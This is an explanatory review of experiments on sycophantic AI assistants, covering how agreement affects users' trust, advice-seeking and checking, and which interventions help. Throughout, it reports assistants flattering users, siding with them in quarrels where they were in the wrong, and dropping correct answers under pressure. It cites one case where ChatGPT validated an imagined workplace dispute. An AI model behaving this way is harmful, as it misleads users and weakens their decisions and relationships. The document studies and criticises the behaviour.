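Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did vary agreement in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. The team, which includes the three researchers who trained the warm models, ran five studies with 3,075 people. In the longest, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. People with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user's plan might be unwise, so that agreement could do harm. All three versions had the same instructions about tone, so the study tested affirmation rather than warmth.

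Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They still preferred to ask people, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). The effect appeared early and persisted across all three weeks, with no sign that it grew.

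People felt increasingly understood by the assistant, and this feeling grew faster when the assistant was sycophantic. But people with the sycophantic assistant did not become more certain of their views, or less humble about what they knew, than people with the neutral one. The shift in advice-seeking was linked to feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful, not to greater certainty. This is some evidence against the idea that agreement works mainly by making people feel sure, at least for personal advice.

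Other month-long studies also suggest that not all effects grow over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations, but the benefit shrank from session to session.

In ordinary use, though, the assistant itself may change. The three-week trial wiped the assistant's memory after every conversation, but many assistants now keep information about their users between conversations. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research on the effects of such features over long interactions. If an assistant becomes more sycophantic as it stores more about a user, the harm could grow even if the user responds to each sycophantic reply in the same way.

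### Would people still ask a friend?

Talking to another person is often the best available check on a personal dilemma. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to describe a situation and name someone they would normally discuss it with. Each person then had a single conversation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, so the average person in the sycophantic group felt this more strongly than about 60% of the neutral group. The sycophantic group also expected it to take more effort to make their confidant understand.

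This may be a loss of independent checking. Someone who thinks she has talked enough about her plan to leave her job may never hear her sister's objection to it. But the researchers measured what people felt and expected, not whether they later had the conversation. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), but spent about as much time with others. They could have spent that time without mentioning the dilemma.

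*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people socialised slightly less after using a chatbot for four weeks. But the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the change.

People also go to friends for comfort, so many conversations with friends aren't attempts to check anything. The evidence supports the modest claim that one sycophantic conversation slightly reduces how much people feel they need another opinion.

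People may have been less motivated to ask for advice, or they may have learned to trust the assistant because its advice seemed helpful. The trial can't separate these two explanations, but nothing in its results suggests that people lost the skill of asking. The trial also can't show whether the trust was deserved, because nobody scored the advice against what happened next.

### When is growing trust reasonable?

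Suppose a user checks an assistant's first 20 answers and finds no mistakes. A standard estimate (one more than the number of errors, divided by two more than the number of answers) gives about a 5% chance of an error in the next answer, so she can sensibly stop checking answers that matter little. But if she already believed the right answer in all 20 cases and the assistant agreed, she has learned almost nothing about how it responds when she is wrong, and has little reason to trust it in those cases.

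Experienced users seem to supervise less closely, but they may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, possibly because they had learned when to step in. The people who stayed long enough to become experienced may also have been more trusting from the start.

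To tell sensible trust from complacency, researchers need to know how much checking would be best. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates this for a flight simulator by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In the model, the best way to monitor the automation was the same however reliable it was. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty. No one seems to have worked out a similar benchmark for chatbot users.

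*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that studies of repeated use also tend to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. A partial exception is *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German institute in each of three waves over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, and people were less confident that they could prove an answer correct when the problem was harder. The study had no comparison group, and people's confidence that they can check an answer doesn't show whether they do check it.

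Learned trust can also lead to lost skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people rely more on an AI when it outperforms them, and their own skill decays when they don't practice. The performance gap then widens, which gives them more reason to rely on the AI. Relying on it can be sensible at each step, but a user who later discovers that the assistant has been agreeing with her mistakes may no longer be able to find them herself.

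## Do users notice excessive agreement, and do they prefer it?

Users could correct for an agreeable assistant if they noticed that it agrees too readily, judged how little its agreement is worth, and acted on that judgement, for example by checking another source. Experiments suggest that people often like agreement and don't always recognise it, and that some who do recognise it carry on as before. These experiments measured trust, preference and judgement, but none counted how often users checked information for themselves.

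### How much more often do assistants take the user's side?

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human advisers in the first part of their Science paper. They gathered 3,027 requests for personal advice that a person had already answered, mostly in top-voted replies on the discussion site Reddit. An AI model then labelled every reply, human or AI. The main measure leaves out replies that took no clear side:

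replies backing the user's action ÷ (replies backing it + replies rejecting it)

This rate was 39% for the human advisers and averaged 87% for the models.

The models affirmed users at more than twice the human rate, a gap of about 48 percentage points. The phrase "49% more often than humans" in the paper's summary sounds like a relative difference, which would put the models' rate at about 58%. The 49 appears to be an average of the 48-point gap and two other results. Models sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and in 47% of clear-cut replies to statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers chose posts with that verdict.

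The gap between models and people in personal advice comes from the replies that take a clear side, according to counts in Cheng and colleagues' appendix. About 70% of replies took no clear side, whether a person or a model wrote them. Models backed the user in 25% of all their replies, about twice the 12% for human advisers, and rejected the user's action in 3%, about a sixth of the 19% for human advisers.

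Strangers on Reddit may be blunter than a friend, so the gap between an assistant and a friend could be smaller. The researchers tested the models in 2025, and the newest was GPT-5. Conlon and Schwardmann rated how much models of different ages agreed with and flattered users in reply to 60 opening messages, and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

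Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, each participant imagined being one of four people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel. One was a man whose news of his wife's pregnancy upset a sister-in-law who had just miscarried. Participants read a reply that either defended the person they had imagined being or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people each had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives.

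People who received the sycophantic replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined quarrels and 1.0 for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. When participants in the imagined quarrels wrote a message to the other person, half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

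Participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot's ability 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Someone who takes every quarrel to the same source hears few other views, although intending to return to an assistant isn't the same as failing to check what it says.

A general distrust of AI did not protect people from the effects of sycophancy. In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half of the 801 participants that a person had written the one they read. Participants who knew the reply came from AI trusted it less and rated it lower. But sycophancy's effect on how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends was not detectably smaller than it was for the other half.

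People who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more by its sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues also looked for remarks about objectivity in participants' comments on the chatbot. Such remarks were rare and credited the two versions with fairness at similar rates, appearing in 7% of comments on the sycophantic version and 8% of comments on the other.

The size of these effects depends on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. In the live experiment, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred the sycophantic one because they enjoyed its support, because they disliked being condemned, or both. Many of the real quarrels were ambiguous, so the condemning chatbot was presumably unfair to some people, who had good reason to trust it less. The researchers tried neutral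 replies but left them out because people often took them as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot, after filtering out any leftover praise and agreement. In one experiment, 1,099 people used either this chatbot or a sycophantic one to think through conflicts. The sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, so both teams' results can be correct. But part of what Cheng and colleagues found may be the effect of criticism, which made people more willing to admit fault.

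### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the accuracy-first version to judge claims on their merits, keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, and remain respectful. They instructed a second version to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the default version no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a different answer to a factual question. The other columns in the table come from real people, of whom 200 discussed three policies and 198 revised two emails.

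| Version | Correct under pressure | Discussions where opinion changed | Discussions where confidence fell | Words added to each email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 14.7 |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 8.8 |

All four versions scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test in which nobody argued with them. The instructions therefore changed how the model responded to pressure but had little effect on its knowledge.

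People who discussed policies with the accuracy-first version rated it lower than the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect (95% interval 0.53 to 1.03), 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The more sycophantic version did not get detectably higher ratings than the default.

This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the discussions were about questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. The accuracy scores came from a separate test that participants never saw, so they had to deal with the assistant's disagreement but had no chance to benefit from its accuracy. The instructions may also have changed the assistant's tone, so people might have accepted the same objections from a friendlier version.

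The odds that people lost confidence in their opinion were about five times as high with the accuracy-first version as with the default (95% interval 1.9 to 13.6). This finding is less solid than it looks, because the overall difference among the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.056), and confidence also fell more often with both sycophantic versions than with the default. On average, people's confidence rose during the discussion with all four versions.

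The accuracy-first version prompted more revisions, but the versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions or how much the emails improved (about 0.3 points on a five-point scale).

### What people choose when they can compare

Most of these participants used only one version of an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues instead had 500 people each describe a personal problem to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, unlabeled and in random order. Each person then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected from an even split.

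People who chose the agreeable assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice the most objective. In another experiment by the same team, 391 people rated a sycophantic assistant higher than a neutral one for care and encouragement, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. Hall and Hart's participants also liked a validating chatbot more than a challenging one.

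Many users therefore seem to want company or comfort, which they can enjoy without mistaking it for good advice. A woman who tells an assistant about an argument with her sister might enjoy its support and still ask a friend whether she behaved badly. But the same conversation also leaves people feeling that they have discussed the matter enough. If most people choose the sycophantic assistant when others are available, offering a choice of personalities won't do much to reduce their exposure to it.

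### When sycophancy lowers trust

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), an earlier experiment, found that users preferred a chatbot that was not sycophantic. Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, participants gave their own answer, could consult a chatbot, and then gave a final answer. Consulting the chatbot was required for the first question and optional for the other two. Half the participants had ordinary ChatGPT, and half had a version built to agree with whatever they had said.

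With ordinary ChatGPT, 47 of 50 participants used the chatbot and followed its answer all three times, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version. Carro also showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along. Among users of the sycophantic version, self-reported trust fell significantly for those who saw the answers (*p* = 0.0016), but not for those who did not (*p* = 0.26). Seeing the mistakes probably reduced trust, although Carro did not test whether the two changes differed from each other.

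Some people recognised the sycophancy without ever learning the correct answers. Of the roughly 25 such people who used the sycophantic version, 16 followed it on all three questions. Yet 15 of those 16 said afterwards that its answers were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them.

This is weak evidence of blind faith in the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot gave the participant's own answer, so participants who "followed" it may just have been sticking with their first guess. Carro also barred people from using the web, books or other people, so those who distrusted the chatbot could act on their doubts only by guessing again.

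The chatbot's agreement was also unusually blatant. Some participants blamed it on the instructions they had to give the chatbot, which drew attention to their beliefs. The study excluded 70 people, some because the chatbot had failed to be sycophantic. Its findings apply more to a chatbot that agrees crudely than to a modern assistant that agrees with a plausible explanation.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o, which either took their side or kept presenting both sides, and either complimented them or used a neutral style. People felt less irritated and resistant when it took their side, but whether this made it seem more authentic depended on the compliments. On a seven-point authenticity scale, the neutral chatbot scored 4.09 when it took the user's side and 3.71 when it presented both sides, while the complimentary one scored 3.55 and 4.03.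 In the statistical model, higher perceived authenticity went with higher trust, so compliments appeared to make people suspicious of agreement they would otherwise have accepted. The differences are small, and the evidence that compliments reversed the effect is moderate (*p* = 0.033).

### Why do the results conflict?

| Study | Task | Alternative to sycophancy | Did people learn of mistakes? | Result |
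|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal quarrels | Condemning the user's actions | No | More trust in the sycophantic chatbot |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy discussions | Putting accuracy first | No | More trust in the default, no further gain from extra sycophancy |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | Neutral or challenging | No | Most chose the sycophantic assistant |
| Carro | Factual questions | Ordinary ChatGPT | Half did | Less reliance on the sycophantic chatbot |
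| *Be Friendly, Not Friends* | Self-driving cars | Balanced information | No | More trust without compliments, less with them |

Differences in task probably explain much of the disagreement. Someone who asks when Napoleon died wants a fact they don't have, so a chatbot that repeats their guess doesn't help. Someone describing a quarrel may want to feel understood, and agreement provides that even when it is undeserved. A wrong date is also easy to check, whereas a man wrongly told that he handled a quarrel well may never find out. Most students in the debugging experiment failed to notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, even though they had scores to judge by, so feedback helps only if people can trace a bad result back to the advice.

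Tone explains some of the rest. Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the replies in one experiment and found a pattern similar to that in the study of self-driving cars. Sycophancy raised ratings of the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply was machine-like, but their regression implies almost no increase when it was warm and human-like. The estimate is imprecise, but two teams have now found that agreement increases trust less when the assistant is also warm.

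However, the style of the replies had no detectable effect on how much they changed people's judgement. Participants who read the warm version rated the adviser lower on integrity but were still about as convinced that they were in the right. Together with the result for replies labelled as AI, this suggests that trusting an adviser less does little to stop people from accepting its flattering conclusions.

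### How do users spot it?

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* shows that people find it fairly easy to recognise sycophancy in someone else's conversation. Its 877 raters thought well of chatbots that seemed excited and badly of ones that fawned, but had mixed responses to uncritical agreement. However, they were reading arguments in which they had no stake, and the sycophantic and challenging chatbots were very different. People who discussed self-driving cars themselves rated the adapting chatbot only slightly more adaptable than the balanced one (4.58 compared with 4.01 out of 7), even though the researchers had made the difference as large as they could.

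Users find it hard to spot bias in a single reply because they don't see what the assistant would have said to someone else. Naveed and Fain had the default model comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems. In 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, its feedback was more positive when the user had said "I really like" the piece.

Some users have found their own ways to detect excessive agreement. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users became suspicious when ChatGPT called every question "fantastic" or "beautiful". Others noticed that it contradicted itself when they reworded a question, or overpraised writing whose faults they already knew. Some compared its answers with search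 results, books or other AI models.

One user, who relied on ChatGPT while building a company, deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Unlike looking up a fact, this tests the assistant rather than a particular claim, but it is useful because it gives a rough estimate of how often the assistant endorses something false. The traveller with the doubtful ticket needed that estimate to decide whether to queue.

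Users who noticed excessive agreement responded in different ways. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT more critical, according to Noshin and colleagues. Some people switched to another assistant, including one who was pleased when Grok called a joke rude, although rudeness is no better evidence of accuracy than praise. Others stopped having personal conversations with AI, and one learned to skip the compliments, but the remaining content may be just as biased towards the user's view. If users treat praise as the main warning sign, a developer who removed the praise but left the agreement would make sycophancy harder to notice.

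Some users welcomed sycophancy, including people dealing with trauma or isolation who said that validation had helped them. Positive feeling about sycophancy or similar behaviour appeared in roughly 10% of the discussions and serious concern in about 9%. These figures are approximate because they come from counting words.

People who discuss sycophancy on a ChatGPT forum are not typical users. They care enough about the product to write about it, and the researchers found their posts by searching for words related to flattery and agreement. Users who never noticed a problem had no reason to post about one, so the study shows that users can detect sycophancy and how they do it, but not how many do.

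Users who notice excessive agreement may notice it late. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) uses the same Reddit data and quotes a user who had asked about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT told the user that their feelings were completely justified and praised their bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided that they had read too much into the colleague's behaviour, and that following the advice would have turned an imaginary dispute into a real one.

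## What gets people to check again, and does it help?

Researchers have tried to reduce overreliance by changing when people see an AI's answer, how it is worded and how the assistant behaves. Several of these changes make people accept fewer wrong answers. There is much less evidence that they get people to consult other sources, and one made people less likely to do so. Most of the experiments used AI systems whose mistakes were unrelated to the user's beliefs, so changes that helped there may not help with an agreeable assistant.

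### Thinking before seeing the answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the photos. In some versions people saw the suggestion at once, while in others they first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for it. The researchers call these obstacles "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

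| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Obstacle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, people did slightly worse with an obstacle when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72% without one. That gap may be due to chance, but it suggests that in avoiding some bad advice, people also rejected some good advice.

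The figures combine the three obstacles, whose effects did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. People found the versions with obstacles more complex, and those who liked or trusted a version more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong.

Answering first is a form of independent checking, because people can then compare the AI's answer with their own reasoning. But the simulated AI never saw what participants had chosen. Someone who types their answer into a chat gives the assistant something to agree with, and in the trial with American doctors, the AI often repeated the diagnoses they had entered. Writing the answer down outside the chat would be safer.

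In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before their final judgement, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

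People accepted flawed drafts least often after the questions about assumptions and most often after the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. People who identified assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, their odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half those of people without questions (*p* = 0.002). These conflicting results make it hard to conclude that the questions helped. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although those questions were associated with the most overreliance.

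Another option is to show users written objections to the AI's suggestions. In a study by Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), 24 people made shortlists with an AI's help, and some also saw brief critiques of its suggestions, along with possible alternatives. The critiques prompted some critical thinking, but a study this small can't establish how much they help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites another study in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when questions made them reason about the AI's answer.

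Paying people for accuracy can also help. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to an AI that was usually wrong almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people asked for the AI's advice less often and got more answers right, though asking less often isn't the same as checking what the AI says. Payment did not detectably reduce the AI's effect on people's willingness to say "I don't know".

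### Answers that express doubt

An assistant could also tell users when it is unsure. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some of these participants, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

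| Version | Correct answers | Reported doing their own internet search | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 92.9% | – |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 19.1% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 27.0% | 2.91 |
| AI with general hedges | 67.9% | 23.2% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points, and an exploratory analysis suggests that people accepted fewer wrong answers. General hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the AI, which gives companies a reason to avoid these hedges.

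The effect of hedging on checking is less clear. Neither kind of hedge significantly changed how often people searched overall, but people who saw first-person hedges reported searching significantly more often for hedged answers (34%) than for the others (23%). Both rates were far below the 93% among people with no AI, so having an answer in front of them reduced searching much more than the hedges restored it.

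Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. People were about equally accurate on hedged answers (76%) and unhedged ones (74%). The hedges may therefore have made people warier of the whole system without showing them which answers to doubt. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers might work better, but language models often give wrong answers in confident language.

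*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that science and technology learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. Shorter answers from the chatbot made errors of logic easier to detect, but didn't lead learners to use other resources more.

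### When more detail reduces checking

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, also used medical questions and an AI that was wrong half the time. Their 192 participants had links and a search box on the same page, and the researchers recorded when people used them. Without any information about uncertainty, people opened links for 56% of the questions and searched for 34%. With a diagram that scored the uncertainty of each step in the AI's reasoning, those rates fell to 32% and 25%. (The paper's odds ratio for searching implies a smaller fall, to about 30%.)

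People may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant said they had not verified anything because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". A woman interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) similarly took a high-confidence label to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

However, people who saw the diagram seem to have chosen their searches better. They searched to check about a third of the wrong answers but only about 15% of the right ones, while people who saw no uncertainty scores checked wrong and right answers at rates that did not differ significantly. Most of the searches the diagram prevented may therefore have been unnecessary. But choosing searches better did not noticeably improve accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

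Showing a single score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but didn't significantly change how often they checked. Highlighting uncertain words didn't change checking either, but it made people agree with the AI more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67%.

In a much larger experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a short exchange with a chatbot about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Labels showing confidence or sources slightly changed how accurate the answer seemed, but their influence on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions rather than checking, because participants judged an example and had no task that required them to look anything up. In ordinary use, people often never learn whether an answer was right, so the impression a label makes may last longer.

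### Sources and contradictions

Clickable sources seem to help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that they increased reliance on correct answers and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on both. Contradictions within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers, but only if people noticed them.

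Sources also have drawbacks. *Is That Clear?* reports that the same research found explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. This doesn't necessarily mean people check less, because a follow-up question goes back to the same assistant. A bigger problem is that people often don't open the links. In the experiment on hedges, people reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but the logs recorded clicks for only 31% to 35%. Some people may have counted reading the listed titles as using the sources.

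Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted to see the relevant passage beside each claim, partly to save effort. Some had followed links to websites that didn't exist. Showing the passage would expose an invented quotation or a misreading, but not what the assistant had left out.

### Warnings about sycophancy

Warnings seem to change people's opinion of a sycophantic assistant more than its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw no warning, while others saw one of three banners above the whole conversation. The mildest stated only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with people even when they were wrong, and the third added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

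The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to return to it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But none of the banners significantly changed how far people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the conflict. People also felt just as understood by the chatbot as before, which may be why it still influenced them.

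The experiment doesn't rule out every useful effect. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The strongest warning could have reduced people's feeling of being in the right by as much as 0.20, but the intervals exclude a benefit of 0.15 or more for their willingness to repair the conflict. The researchers also cite a second experiment in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced in political discussions.

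Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether people checked information for themselves. A person can feel in the right after a conversation and still ask a friend about it later, perhaps because of the warning. But a general warning gives the user nothing specific to look up. The man with the coughing theory could read that his assistant may agree with him when he is wrong and still assume that he is right this time.

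Teaching people about sycophancy has had similarly limited results. The special lesson in the survival-ranking experiment did not detectably improve people's final rankings.

### Changing the assistant

A less sycophantic assistant could protect people who never check its answers. How sycophantic an assistant is depends partly on how users word their messages. In *Ask don't tell* (2026), researchers reduced sycophancy by having a model turn users' statements into questions before answering, which worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the study used a controlled set of yes-or-no questions to isolate the effect of how users frame their messages.

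Users can do the same thing themselves. The man could ask whether coughing stops a heart attack instead of saying that it does. The question still shows what he is interested in, but not which answer he wants. The researchers measured models' replies, not whether people who ask this way make better decisions or check more.

Stronger instructions can also help, as with the accuracy-first assistant that Naveed and Fain tested. People rated it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. A company might therefore lose some approval without making an assistant that people dislike.

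Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two gentler changes. The assistant could include several perspectives in a reply, and it could ask questions before validating the user. The four-week news study weakly supports asking questions. All of these changes could make an assistant's agreement more informative, in which case users would sensibly check less. Researchers who counted only page visits might then conclude that a change had failed when it had worked.

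### Does checking lead to better answers?

In the experiment on hedges, people who searched for themselves scored 74%, compared with 64% for people who used an AI. But that AI was wrong half the time, and other studies are less encouraging. Yazan and colleagues found that opening more web pages did not predict more correct answers. In the small study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, the average share of correct answers to four medical questions was 64% before people searched or chatted and 61% afterwards, because losses on two questions offset gains on the other two.

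In five experiments reported in *Nature*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) found that searching online to evaluate a false news article made people more likely to believe it. The researchers recorded people's search results with a browser extension and found that the effect was concentrated among those whose search engine returned low-quality pages.

They explain this with "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. Unreliable sites may copy a new false story before fact-checkers reach it. Someone who pastes the story's headline into a search engine is likely to find those copies, because they use the same words. To the searcher, five sites that repeat one invented story look like five independent confirmations.

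The myth about coughing should be easier to check, because it is old and heart charities have published corrections. A private theory a user has developed over weeks with an agreeable assistant may be harder to check. Nobody has written a page refuting it, and a search for terms the assistant invented may return nothing or other people's similar theories. The user would do better to show the theory to someone who knows the subject.

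The findings also suggest that a reminder to "look it up" is incomplete. It helps to decide where to look before searching and to leave the assistant's conclusion out of the search. For instance, a user could open a heart charity's site and look for its advice on what to do during a heart attack.

### Can a second AI do the checking?

Asking another assistant is quick, but few people seem to do it. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, the two least common ways to check were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was. People most often looked for more information online.

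The value of a second AI depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two assistants each get 14% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 2% of questions, and an answer they agree on will have about a 3% chance of being wrong. Now suppose that whenever the first is wrong, the second is wrong half the time. Both will then be wrong on 7% of questions, and an answer they agree on will have about an 8% chance of being wrong. That is still better than the 14% for one assistant alone, but the improvement is much smaller than a user would expect if they assumed the errors were unrelated.

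Two assistants could make the same error because they learned from similar text or found the same bad page on the web. A user can also cause a shared error by telling both what he believes, because if both lean towards agreement, their matching answers may reflect only his message. He can reduce this risk by asking the second assistant a neutral question without showing it the first one's reply. He could also ask it for the best source on each side and read those sources, which would give him evidence that doesn't depend on either assistant's judgement.

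### When checking less is reasonable

Yazan and colleagues note that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance, and that some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when it is far more accurate than people are. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, accepting every AI suggestion would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time, but people with the AI averaged only 56% or 57%.

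Many experiments make caution look better than it would be in ordinary use, because they use an AI that is wrong half the time. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no uncertainty scores accepted about 82% of the AI's right answers and about half of its wrong ones. This made them 66% accurate, compared with 50% if they had accepted everything. But if the AI had been right more than about three-quarters of the time, people who accepted and rejected answers at the same rates would have done worse than if they had accepted everything. With an AI that was right 86% of the time, they would have been about 78% accurate instead of 86%. In practice, people would probably reject fewer answers from a better AI.

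A person who knows little about a subject may have the most to gain from relying on an assistant, because their own judgement is a poor alternative. Researchers studying this question, whose work MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes, suggest that such a person may benefit from relying more on an assistant, even a sycophantic one, while someone who already overrelies on it may not.

Current assistants still make enough mistakes for some checks to be worthwhile. NPR reported in November 2026 that, in a test of seven chatbots, 14% of their October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. A voter who followed every answer might do better on average than one who guessed, but a single wrong deadline could keep them from voting. They can check the answer on an election office's website in a minute, which is little effort compared with the expected loss from not checking.

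An average error rate can also be misleading for an agreeable assistant, because it may abandon a right answer when the user keeps pushing for another. Someone who asks a neutral question about an unfamiliar subject may have good reason to accept the reply. They have less reason to accept the same answer from the same assistant if they have first argued for a belief of their own.
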